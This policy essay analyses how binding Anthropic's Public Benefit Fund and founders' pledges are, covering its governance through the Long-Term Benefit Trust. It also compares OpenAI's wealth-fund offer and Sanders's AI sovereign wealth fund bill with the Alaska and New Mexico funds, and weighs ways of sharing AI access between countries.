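Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) sets out the original terms. The company would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The Fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. It would not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. It might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic mentioned workers affected by AI as one possible focus.

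Eight days later Anthropic filed its Form S-1, which describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the two documents. By the time of the S-1, Anthropic had given the Fund 846,840,960 shares, which was 5% of its shares on 30 June, counting those it might still have to issue, for example to staff. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote. Anthropic may have obtained consent in the meantime, since a private company can often get it in writing from its main shareholders, but it hadn't said so.

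The S-1 also made the offer price the baseline, and Anthropic set that price at $83 on 18 November. How the Fund will be run is still open. On 23 November, Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company would disclose more in the coming months and had announced no timetable for giving money away.

| | Announcement, 18 October | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|
| First contribution | 5% of shares, if stockholders approve | 846.8 million shares already in the Fund |
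| Baseline | To follow | $83 a share |
| Further shares | 2% for each 50% rise, if the board chooses | Up to 2% for each 50% rise above the previous milestone, if the board chooses |
| Governance and reporting | Details "in the coming months" | Still to follow |
| Lobbying ban | Covers the Fund's Anthropic shares | Absent from the October S-1 |

### What the steps are worth

At the offer price, the Fund's shares were worth $70.3 billion, about 4.7% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. The stake was slightly below 5% because Anthropic had issued more shares since June.

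Under the S-1, each step is 50% above the previous milestone, so the first comes at $124.50 and the second at $186.75. The announcement could also be read to mean that every step is half the baseline, which would put the second at $166.

| Share price | The Fund's largest possible stake | Value of that stake | Value if the board adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | 4.7% | $70 billion | $70 billion |
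| $124.50 | 6.6% | $150 billion | $105 billion |
| $186.75 | 8.4% | $294 billion | $158 billion |

These figures assume that Anthropic has 18.1 billion shares, as its valuation implies, and issues no more, and that the Fund sells none of its own. By the second step, the board's decisions would be worth $136 billion to the Fund.

Compounding matters much more if Anthropic becomes far more valuable. If the share price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones, and the Fund could own at most about 14% of the company. If the milestones were instead spaced evenly, at steps of half the baseline, the price would pass 18 of them and the Fund could own up to a third. Compounding therefore makes the Fund's share rise much more slowly than payments under the windfall function, which takes half of any profit in its top bracket.

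The share price is a good trigger in that anyone can look it up and Anthropic can't understate it the way a firm might understate its profit. A brief spike doesn't count, because the price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its ten-day average must be above the milestone just before the board issues the shares. On 23 November the price was $87.64 and would have had to rise 42% to reach the first milestone.

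But the announcement referred to the company's value, and the S-1 refers to the price of one share. If Anthropic doubled its value by issuing shares to buy a company as large as itself, the share price might not move, and the Fund would get nothing more.

### What the board has to do

Reaching a milestone only permits the board to act. Under the S-1, the board "may, in its discretion" issue up to 2%, so Anthropic could pass every milestone and add nothing to the fund without breaking its promise.

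Anthropic compares the arrangement to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead. The comparison omits that an executive who meets the target normally has a contract and can sue for the shares, while the Fund has no such contract and is owned by the company it would have to sue.

The board may well decide to add shares anyway. If the price had risen by 50% and the board then issued the full 2%, existing shareholders would still be about 47% better off. They would probably mind dilution least just after a large gain.

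The ban on political spending is also narrow, because it covers only the Fund's Anthropic shares. It should keep the Fund from becoming a political tool if Anthropic sticks to it, but Anthropic can still spend other money on politics. In 2026, the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### Have the shares left Anthropic's control?

Anthropic's board decides what the Fund gives and to whom until the board approves a governance structure for it. The Fund may sell its shares. The owner of an LLC can normally rewrite the company's rules, or close it and take back its assets, unless the owner has given up that power. Anthropic hasn't announced that it has given up that power over the Fund.

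The Fund's shares legally exist, but Anthropic doesn't count them as outstanding for accounting purposes while its own subsidiary holds them. If the Fund never gave them away, the other shareholders would in effect own the whole company. Their shares would be worth about 4.9% more than if the Fund's stake went to outsiders, a gain of $70 billion at the offer price.

That gain could tempt Anthropic's directors in a bad year. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it is not short of money now. But if revenue fell short and it had to issue many new shares at a low price, the directors might want to cancel the Fund's shares to limit other shareholders' losses.

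Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving. This is reasonable, because an American charity can generally pay individuals only for charitable purposes, such as relieving poverty, which might rule out payments to everyone in an occupation or a region. But Anthropic could have this flexibility without keeping the power to give nothing. It could hand ownership of the LLC to an independent body, or commit to a minimum payout each year and leave the choice of recipients open.

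Creating the shares before the stock market listing was real progress, even though Anthropic still controls them. People who bought at $83 could read about the Fund first, so they would have a weak case for complaining later that the board had given away their money. Directors who signed the Windfall Clause would not have that protection against investors who had never heard of it.

Outside the Fund, the company has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area. These commitments total less than 0.6% of the Fund's value at the offer price, but they are a better guide to the company's intentions than the Fund, which is only weeks old.

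### Who could object?

If the board added nothing to the Fund and paid nothing out for ten years, no beneficiary could sue, because Anthropic hasn't named any. State attorneys general oversee charities, and two of them used that authority to win concessions from OpenAI. But the Fund is part of a for-profit company, so they probably couldn't intervene unless its shares had passed to a charity.

Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But Anthropic told them that further contributions were at the board's discretion, so the statement would still be true if the board contributed nothing more.

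Shareholders could also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and if such a company is listed, Delaware's General Corporation Law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of its stock sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose. A campaign group could buy that much stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, but it would then have to persuade a judge to overrule the directors, which Delaware courts rarely do. Ordinary shareholders would have little reason to join, since they would be asking the company to give away part of their own wealth.

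### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

This leaves the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so, unlike ordinary shareholders, they should gain nothing if the Fund's money stays in the company.

The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. An LLC of seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds another. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Neither special share carries any right to profits. Anthropic still calls an eighth person, Ben Mann, a co-founder, but he isn't in the LLC, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven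 founders who will control Anthropic*.

If the share price passed a milestone and the three directors elected by the general vote opposed adding to the Fund, the four directors chosen by the trust could outvote them. Those four could also set a payout schedule or put the Fund under independent control. The trust can't order them to do any of this, but it can choose directors who want to and replace those who don't.

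In practice the trust's majority has been less secure. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October. That left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote. Zinner adds that one of the trust's seats is subject to a further approval requirement.

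The trust may also not see the Fund as its concern. In *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it doesn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the trust should deal mainly with extreme events and long-range issues. Adding $45 billion to the Fund isn't a day-to-day decision, but nothing Anthropic has announced gives the trust a specific duty to make sure the Fund pays.

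The current trustees seem well suited to overseeing the Fund. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Another trustee, Ben Bernanke, chaired the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That is a serious criticism of how the trust serves its main purpose, but the Fund largely needs good governance.

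Trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. This protects them from the company, but it also leaves the public with no say if they neglect the Fund.

Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of shares that carry voting rights only on limited matters. Popular AI (2026) describes these matters as specified protections in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

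Outsiders had long found it hard to learn how an override would work. An older charter let stockholders change the trust's terms by a large enough vote, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no way to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the trust opaque.

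Some power to override the trust is defensible, because somebody should be able to stop five people who appoint their own successors from making terrible decisions. But founders and employees own a lot of Anthropic's ordinary shares, so they would gain if the Fund never paid out.

The founders' special share, and the control it gives them, lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in the LLC for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so if the largest gains come decades from now, it may be the only one of the two still in place.

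### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropic causes. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that together they own about 1.69 billion shares. At the offer price, the pledged shares are worth $112 billion, considerably more than the Fund.

The pledges have no legal force, so a founder could keep everything without breaching a contract, though that would break a very public promise. The S-1 calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients.

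According to Anthropic, the founders made the pledge when they started the company and their shares were worth very little. They could have bound themselves cheaply then by giving shares to an independent holder. But they would have had to choose that holder long before they knew how large the gift would be or what the world would need.

The founders could give the shares away now without losing much control of the company. A founder can stay in the LLC by keeping 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. This removes one reason to delay giving, but it also means that keeping the pledge would distribute the founders' wealth and leave their power concentrated.

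If the founders keep their pledges, they will have less reason to deprive the Fund of money. Cancelling the Fund's stake would add about $7 billion to the value of the founders' shares at the offer price. If they gave away 80%, they would together keep only $1.4 billion of that.

It is too early to judge whether the founders will keep their pledges. They can't freely sell or give away most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, though some may become available after about six months. A lack of large gifts before late 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that they won't follow through.

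### Is a fifth of the company committed?

Anthropic says "roughly 20%" of its shares will go to the public good. This includes the Fund, the founders' pledges, and a matching scheme for staff. About half the staff have pledged shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Anthropic hasn't said how much each part contributes, but other published figures allow a rough check.

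| | Shares | Share of the company in June 2026 | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | $70.3 billion |
| Founders' pledges | 1,352 million | 8.0% | $112.2 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 242 million | 1.4% | $20.1 billion |
| Company match | 558 million | 3.3% | $46.3 billion |
| Total | 2,999 million | 17.7% | $248.9 billion |

The employee and matching figures come from TechCrunch's estimates of $23 billion and $53 billion, at about $95 a share, as reported by Canelakes. These estimates could easily be wrong by enough to explain the gap, so Anthropic's 20% looks like a fair, if slightly generous, rounding.

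The word "committed" is harder to defend. The founders' pledges make up 45% of the total, and the founders can revoke them at any time. The Fund makes up another 28%, and the company controls it. The match is probably firmer, because Anthropic filed the plan documents containing the matching ratios with its S-1 and recorded $541 million in expenses for the scheme in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses.

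Even the employees' gifts may take years to reach people who need them. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing. Some employees put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Donors can't take the money back, but American law doesn't require these funds to pay out any of it in a given year.

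## Public wealth funds and a tax paid in AI company shares

Anthropic still controls its Public Benefit Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation decides when to sell its shares and what to do with the money. A government could hold shares for the public instead, through a public wealth fund, which is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the public budget. Norway's fund, built from oil revenue, now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

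Two American proposals from 2026 would create a public wealth fund for AI. OpenAI suggested one that companies and the government would design together, and has reportedly offered up to 5% of its own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make AI companies hand over 50% of their shares.

### A gift of 5% or a tax of 50%

OpenAI outlined a Public Wealth Fund in its April 2026 policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, whose ideas it calls "early and exploratory". The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund, and doesn't specify its size, a funding formula or rules for running it.

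OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to the federal government under an offer reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Sam Altman wants every leading American developer to give the same percentage, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reported in July.

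Sanders's bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company. For example, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. Its existing owners would keep all their shares, but their combined stake would fall from 100% to 50%.

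The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would have a seven-member commission vote the government's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. These directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them.

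| | OpenAI's fund and reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI, and any other developer that agrees | Every company with more than $200 million in AI sales |
| What changes hands? | 1% to 5% of the company, as a gift | 50% of the company, in new shares |
| Who votes the shares? | Undecided | The commission |
| Who receives the returns? | Citizens, directly | People in the United States, through payments or public services, as Congress decides |
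| Position in December 2026 | No known agreement | In committee |

Neither proposal is close to taking effect. The talks about OpenAI's offer were "very preliminary" in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee in June with no co-sponsors (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

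### What each resident would receive

Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of roughly 340 million residents.

OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, and at the same 5% payout, each resident would get about $9 a year.

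Sanders would take a stake ten times as large, and the companies in his estimate are worth about eleven times as much as OpenAI. The table shows the effect of each difference separately, using Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its share sale.

| Companies that contribute | Combined value | Yearly payment from a 5% stake | Yearly payment from a 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | $1.25 trillion | $9 | $92 |
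| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.75 trillion | $20 | $202 |
| All the companies in Sanders's estimate | $14 trillion | $103 | $1,029 |

The $7 trillion figure is hard to check. In June, the three AI developers preparing to list their shares (SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI) were together worth $3.6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). Half of that is $1.8 trillion, so most of the estimate must come from other companies, such as chipmakers. Some of it probably comes from AI businesses that are still part of larger companies. The bill would require those companies to split them off within 90 days, and nobody knows what those businesses would be worth on their own.

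It's also unclear where the cash would come from. Fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none, and under the bill, the fund wouldn't have to sell shares to pay the public. If the fund sold nothing and the companies paid out 0.5% of their value in dividends each year, residents would get $103 each, a tenth of what Sanders promises. The fund could instead sell 5% of its shares every year, but its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

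The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for its shares, but if share prices halved, a payment set at 5% of the fund's value would also halve.

### How the bill would bind companies

The tax would apply whether or not a company had made any promise, so a company could hardly avoid it by breaking one. The company would have to issue the shares even if its own charter forbade it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which is critical of the bill, points out that the bill would override the board and shareholder votes that new shares normally require.

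Checking compliance would also be fairly easy. According to the published summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, businesses that buy more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the purchases to the tax authorities. A company that underpaid would owe extra shares, calculated as if the tax rate were 60%. If a company would lose 60% of its equity when caught cheating and 50% when complying, cheating would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught were below about 83%. The chance is surely higher for a company with a public share register and thousands of large customers.

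Companies would almost certainly sue, arguing that the government was taking their property without compensation. But if they lost, the government would own the shares, and the companies' directors could not later cancel them.

### How little it would bind Congress

The bill contains no penalty for a government that keeps the money. Each year, an amount equal to 5% of the fund's value would be "authorized to be appropriated". In the American budget process, an authorisation lets Congress provide money through a later law, called an appropriation, but doesn't release any itself. Congress would have to vote for the payments every year, and it could fund health care, education or housing instead of sending cheques. If Congress approved no money, residents would not be owed anything they could sue for.

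The bill guarantees that the government gets the shares, but leaves it to future Congresses to make sure that the gains from AI improve people's lives. Sanders's office therefore goes too far when it says the bill would "guarantee" that result.

A permanent appropriation would help. Social Security, the federal pension scheme, has one, so pensions go out each month unless Congress passes a law to stop them. Politicians find it much harder to vote for a cut than to let a payment lapse. But this protection is only political. In 1960 the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, and Congress can normally repeal laws passed by an earlier Congress.

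The commission's independence is uncertain too. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has struck down similar protections for the heads of other agencies, so this protection might not survive.

### Alaska's dividend

The Alaska Permanent Fund, which both Sanders and Altman treat as a model, has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's income from mineral leases and royalties into the fund. The amendment bars legislators from spending the principal, but they control the dividend payments.

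An ordinary statute sets the dividend. The state adds up the fund's net income over the last five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $15 billion in five years, $1.575 billion would go to dividends, or $2,500 for each of 630,000 eligible residents.

In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Alaska had a budget deficit of more than $3 billion. The legislature had approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under the formula, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

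State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the statute transferred the money automatically, so there was nothing for the governor to veto. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The state constitution generally bans laws that reserve revenue for a particular purpose. The 1976 amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund, but the court found that this exception didn't cover dividends. Dividends therefore need an appropriation every year, like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

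The formula is still law, but legislators have set the dividend themselves each year since. The findings in Sanders's bill list dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The bill cites these payments as evidence that wealth funds work, but they also show how little residents can rely on the amount. Under the formula, the 2025 dividend would have been well over $3,000.

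Alaska's politicians have a reason to keep paying some dividend, because the people who receive it also vote. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but he couldn't get the legislature to fund them because the same money also pays for schools and other services. Voters have kept the state paying a dividend, but they haven't made it follow its own formula for the amount.

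Congress would face a similar temptation in most years because, as Zuckerman points out, the federal government runs a deficit. He reports economists' warnings that it would have to borrow to finance a wealth fund. It wouldn't have to borrow for shares it receives for nothing, but legislators who needed to reduce borrowing would find $350 billion a year very attractive.

### New Mexico's stronger protection

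New Mexico's Land Grant Permanent Fund, which supports schools and other public institutions, has much better protection. The state constitution sets the yearly payment at 5% of the fund's average value over five years. In 2022 voters added another 1.25%, for schools and early childhood education. Neither a governor's veto nor an ordinary budget vote can reduce these payments.

The federal government can also enforce the promise. Much of the fund's wealth comes from land that Congress granted to New Mexico under a 1910 law, and that law makes the US attorney general responsible for suing if the state misuses the proceeds. In 1919 the US Supreme Court stopped New Mexico from spending part of its income from the land on advertising the state. The 2022 change also needed Congress's consent.

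Even so, legislators can offset the fund's payments to schools by giving schools less from other taxes. This would be harder if the fund sent cheques directly to residents.

No higher government can hold Congress to a promise. A constitutional amendment would bind it, but that needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. A more practical option is to give the shares, or units in a fund that holds them, directly to residents. Altman has considered something like this, in a pitch that combined the Alaska fund with Trump Accounts (tax-favoured investment accounts for children), according to Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake*.

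Each resident's part of a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $184. Once people owned the shares, the government would normally have to compensate them for taking the shares back, though it could still tax the gains. But many people might sell early and miss most of the growth, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. People born later would get nothing unless the government kept some shares for them.

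### Would a shareholder government regulate gently?

Axios warns that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of the company's models. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, or $125 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $6.25 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $62.5 billion.

The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' profits, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake would add fairly little to that interest, but a 50% stake would add a lot. Monthly or yearly cheques to voters might matter more than the stake itself, since voters would see their payments fall when a rule hurt AI companies.

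Sanders answers that the commission would use its votes to make companies safer, and the bill forbids using the fund to bail them out. Government directors might well stop a reckless release. But the commission must also promote "financial solvency", and other agencies would still write the rules, under a president and Congress who wanted the money. The commission would also own half of every competitor. The bill prohibits it from coordinating the companies, but it would gain little when one took customers from another.

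Norway largely avoids the conflict by investing its fund only abroad. An American fund could sell its AI shares gradually and buy a broad mix of assets. U.S. regulators would then have less reason to protect AI companies, but residents would miss much of the gain if a few of those companies became enormously valuable.

A voluntary gift also raises the worry that a company is buying favour. News of OpenAI's offer came six days after the company delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" than a way to share benefits with the public. The terms could also matter after the gift, and The Next Web (2026) notes that nobody has settled what voting rights the shares would carry or who would run the fund.

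Supporters of government stakes can point to Intel. The US government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker in August 2025, and the shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, though other chip companies also did well. This is evidence that the state can make money from such stakes, but weaker evidence that it will share the money, because it has no duty to pass the gain on to residents.

The simplest protection against favouritism is to fix one percentage by law for every large developer, so that none can offer more in return for gentler treatment. Altman's plan for equal contributions comes close to this. If Congress made the contributions compulsory, they would be a tax like Sanders's, but a tenth as large.

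### Would companies or investors leave?

Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect Sanders's tax to drive AI companies offshore. The bill makes this difficult for companies already in the United States. A company that moved its headquarters abroad on paper would generally still owe the tax if its former shareholders held more than half of the new company, or if its managers and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income stayed in the United States.

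New companies are a bigger problem. A start-up would owe nothing with $199 million in AI sales but half its equity with $201 million. Investors would expect this and might instead fund a competitor in Canada or Britain. The bill's definition covers "any corporation", which could include foreign ones, but the US government would struggle to collect shares from a company with no American business.

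The nominally one-time tax would also recur whenever a company issued new shares, because the company would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares. Of the company's new $110 billion value, the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. Half of the money raised has in effect gone to the fund. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to invest less.

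Congress could make this part of the bill much milder by requiring matching shares only when a company issued stock below its market value. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund would lose nothing when a company sold new shares at a fair price. A lower rate would also reduce the harm. An investor who expected to triple her money would still get back 2.85 times her investment after a 5% levy, but only 1.5 times after a 50% levy.

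### Americans only

Sanders's bill justifies the tax on the grounds that AI draws on "humanity's collective intelligence" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the payments would go only to people in the United States. If $350 billion a year were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would receive about $43 a year.

The tax would even take something from everyone else, because it would halve the OpenAI Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI, and the Foundation's mission covers all of humanity.

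Congress answers to American voters, who probably wouldn't support a tax whose proceeds went mostly abroad. A fund could still reserve a fixed part for other countries. At 10%, that would be $35 billion a year, but foreigners would have even less power than Alaskans to object if Congress stopped paying.

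## Sharing access to AI between countries

People outside the United States would receive nothing from Sanders's fund, but they could still gain from using AI or from having the means to build it. Governments and developers offered other countries substantial access in 2025 and 2026. Most of these are offers to sell, and they last only as long as both the seller and its government want them to.

### What to share, and why

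Clare and colleagues describe three things a country or company can share. The first is the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The second is finished models, which it can run on its own servers for others to use or release as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The third is financial proceeds, such as profits, company shares or tax revenue. Resources and models are forms of access, while financial proceeds are outcomes.

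The best option depends on the motive. Someone who mainly wants to reduce poverty has good reason to prefer money or cheap services. A government that wants to stop depending on foreign AI needs chips and engineers. A leading AI state may want customers, allies or wider acceptance of its safety standards. These motives can conflict, because a state that shares AI to gain influence will prefer access it can withdraw, which a country seeking independence should avoid.

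Sharing the winner's gains could make an AI race between countries less dangerous, as the Windfall Clause might for a race between firms. But Clare and colleagues point to models in which sharing the technology itself makes the race more dangerous, because it can bring a country that had been too far behind to compete close enough to try.

### Access compared with money

| Form of sharing | What the recipient needs first | What the giver can withdraw later | What outsiders can verify | Main risk of misuse |
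|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on the developer's servers | Internet, devices, basic skills | All further use, at once | Price and availability, but not easily quality | Cyberattacks or fraud, though the developer can block users |
| Downloadable weights | Chips, power, engineers | Only future versions | Whether the files are public | The same, without the developer's safeguards |
| Computing power in a foreign cloud | Internet, engineers | All further use, at once | Bills and hours supplied | Training dangerous models |
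| Chips in the country | Steady power, cooling, engineers | New chips, parts and support | Deliveries, but not easily use | Smuggling, or renting the chips to banned users |
| Money | A reliable way to pay people | Future payments | Amounts paid | Theft by officials |
| Company shares | A trustworthy holder | Very little | Holdings and dividends | Theft, or sale for officials' benefit |

About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people were online in 2023, and a study that Clare and colleagues cite found that 47% of people in cities were online, compared with 12% in the countryside. Free access to a model would therefore help city dwellers first. Using chips takes even more support, because a country must be able to power them and keep the people who can run them. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained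 in India stayed there.

Money is useful without any of this, and the recipient can spend it on AI or something else. But a promise of money is no easier to rely on than a promise of access. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the aid target of 0.7% of national income that the UN set in 1970.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for providing technology instead of foreign aid or institutional reform. Aid often comes with conditions that distort how people use it, and reforming institutions can take decades. Mobile phones have raised incomes and improved education and public health in poor countries without many of these problems. They are an encouraging precedent, but a phone keeps working if its maker loses interest in the country, while a model on the developer's servers does not.

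Access is also harder to measure than money, since it is easy to confirm that a bank transfer of $10 million has arrived. Anyone can check whether a service is available in Malawi, but it is much harder to tell whether the developer has lowered the usage limits or begun sending Malawian users' requests to a smaller model.

Sharing access to AI can directly spread dangerous capabilities. Sharing money doesn't, although money can also pay for harmful things. A provider of models or cloud computing can keep some control by refusing requests, banning users or looking for signs that a customer is training a high-risk model. But it can also use that control to cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to safety.

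### The same $100 million spent three ways

Suppose a donor has $100 million a year for a country of 20 million people, where the average income is $1,000 a year and 37% of people are online. That comes to $5 per person, or 0.5% of national income.

**Model access.** At $20 a month, the donor could buy subscriptions for about 417,000 people, or one in 18 of those online.

**Computing capacity.** The donor could pay for about 8,000 advanced chips, if each costs $50,000 to buy and install, lasts five years and needs $2,500 a year for electricity, repairs and staff. The chips would draw roughly 12 megawatts day and night. They could run a downloadable model for far more people than the subscriptions would reach. If eight chips can answer 100 people at once, and at most 2% of users are active at any moment, the 8,000 chips could serve 5 million people. Heavy users of AI agents would reduce that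 number a lot.

**Cash.** If delivery costs 10%, the donor could give $45 a year to each of the 2 million poorest people.

| | Subscriptions | Chips | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 417,000 | Up to 5 million | 2 million |
| Who benefits first? | People already online | Engineers, then people online | The poorest tenth |
| What remains if the donor stops after two years? | Skills and finished work | The chips, if the country can find $20 million a year to run them | Whatever people bought or saved |

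The chips cost $400 million at the outset and only $20 million a year afterwards. Once the donor has paid for them, it can no longer withdraw four-fifths of the five-year budget. That makes chips a stronger commitment than subscriptions, but a very poor use of money in a country without reliable electricity.

Few of the poorest people would choose a subscription over cash, since $45 would pay for little more than two months of access. Subscriptions make more sense for people who serve many others. Providing them to 100,000 nurses, teachers and farm advisers would cost $24 million and leave enough to give 1.5 million people $45 each. The donor should first test whether subscriptions improve these workers' performance.

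A developer can also make a gift of access look more generous than it is by valuing it at the retail price. If a subscription sells for $240 but costs $60 to provide, the developer can keep a promise of "$100 million of AI access" by spending $25 million. A promise of access should therefore specify the quantity and quality of service as well as its value.

### What governments and developers have offered

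The American government has the most ambitious programme. The Trump administration created it through a 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to sell packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications abroad. The order offers companies loans, guarantees, insurance and other help, and one of its stated aims is to "secure our continued technological dominance".

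In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups of companies for the American SI Exports list (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). (The US government now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers, and the companies will get faster export reviews. From 30 November other companies could apply for help with single deals.

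The order doesn't commit the government to supply any particular country and, like most executive orders, it creates no enforceable rights. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Cheap finance could help poorer buyers, but America's export bank started slowly, authorising less than $8 million to help countries buy American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

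Deals with rich buyers involve much larger sums. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. American officials will monitor compliance with the deal's strict security conditions. The deal permits purchases up to these limits but sets no minimum.

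Developers have made their own deals with countries. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which would use more than 80 times as much power as the chips in the example. The United Arab Emirates also agreed to invest in American data centres.

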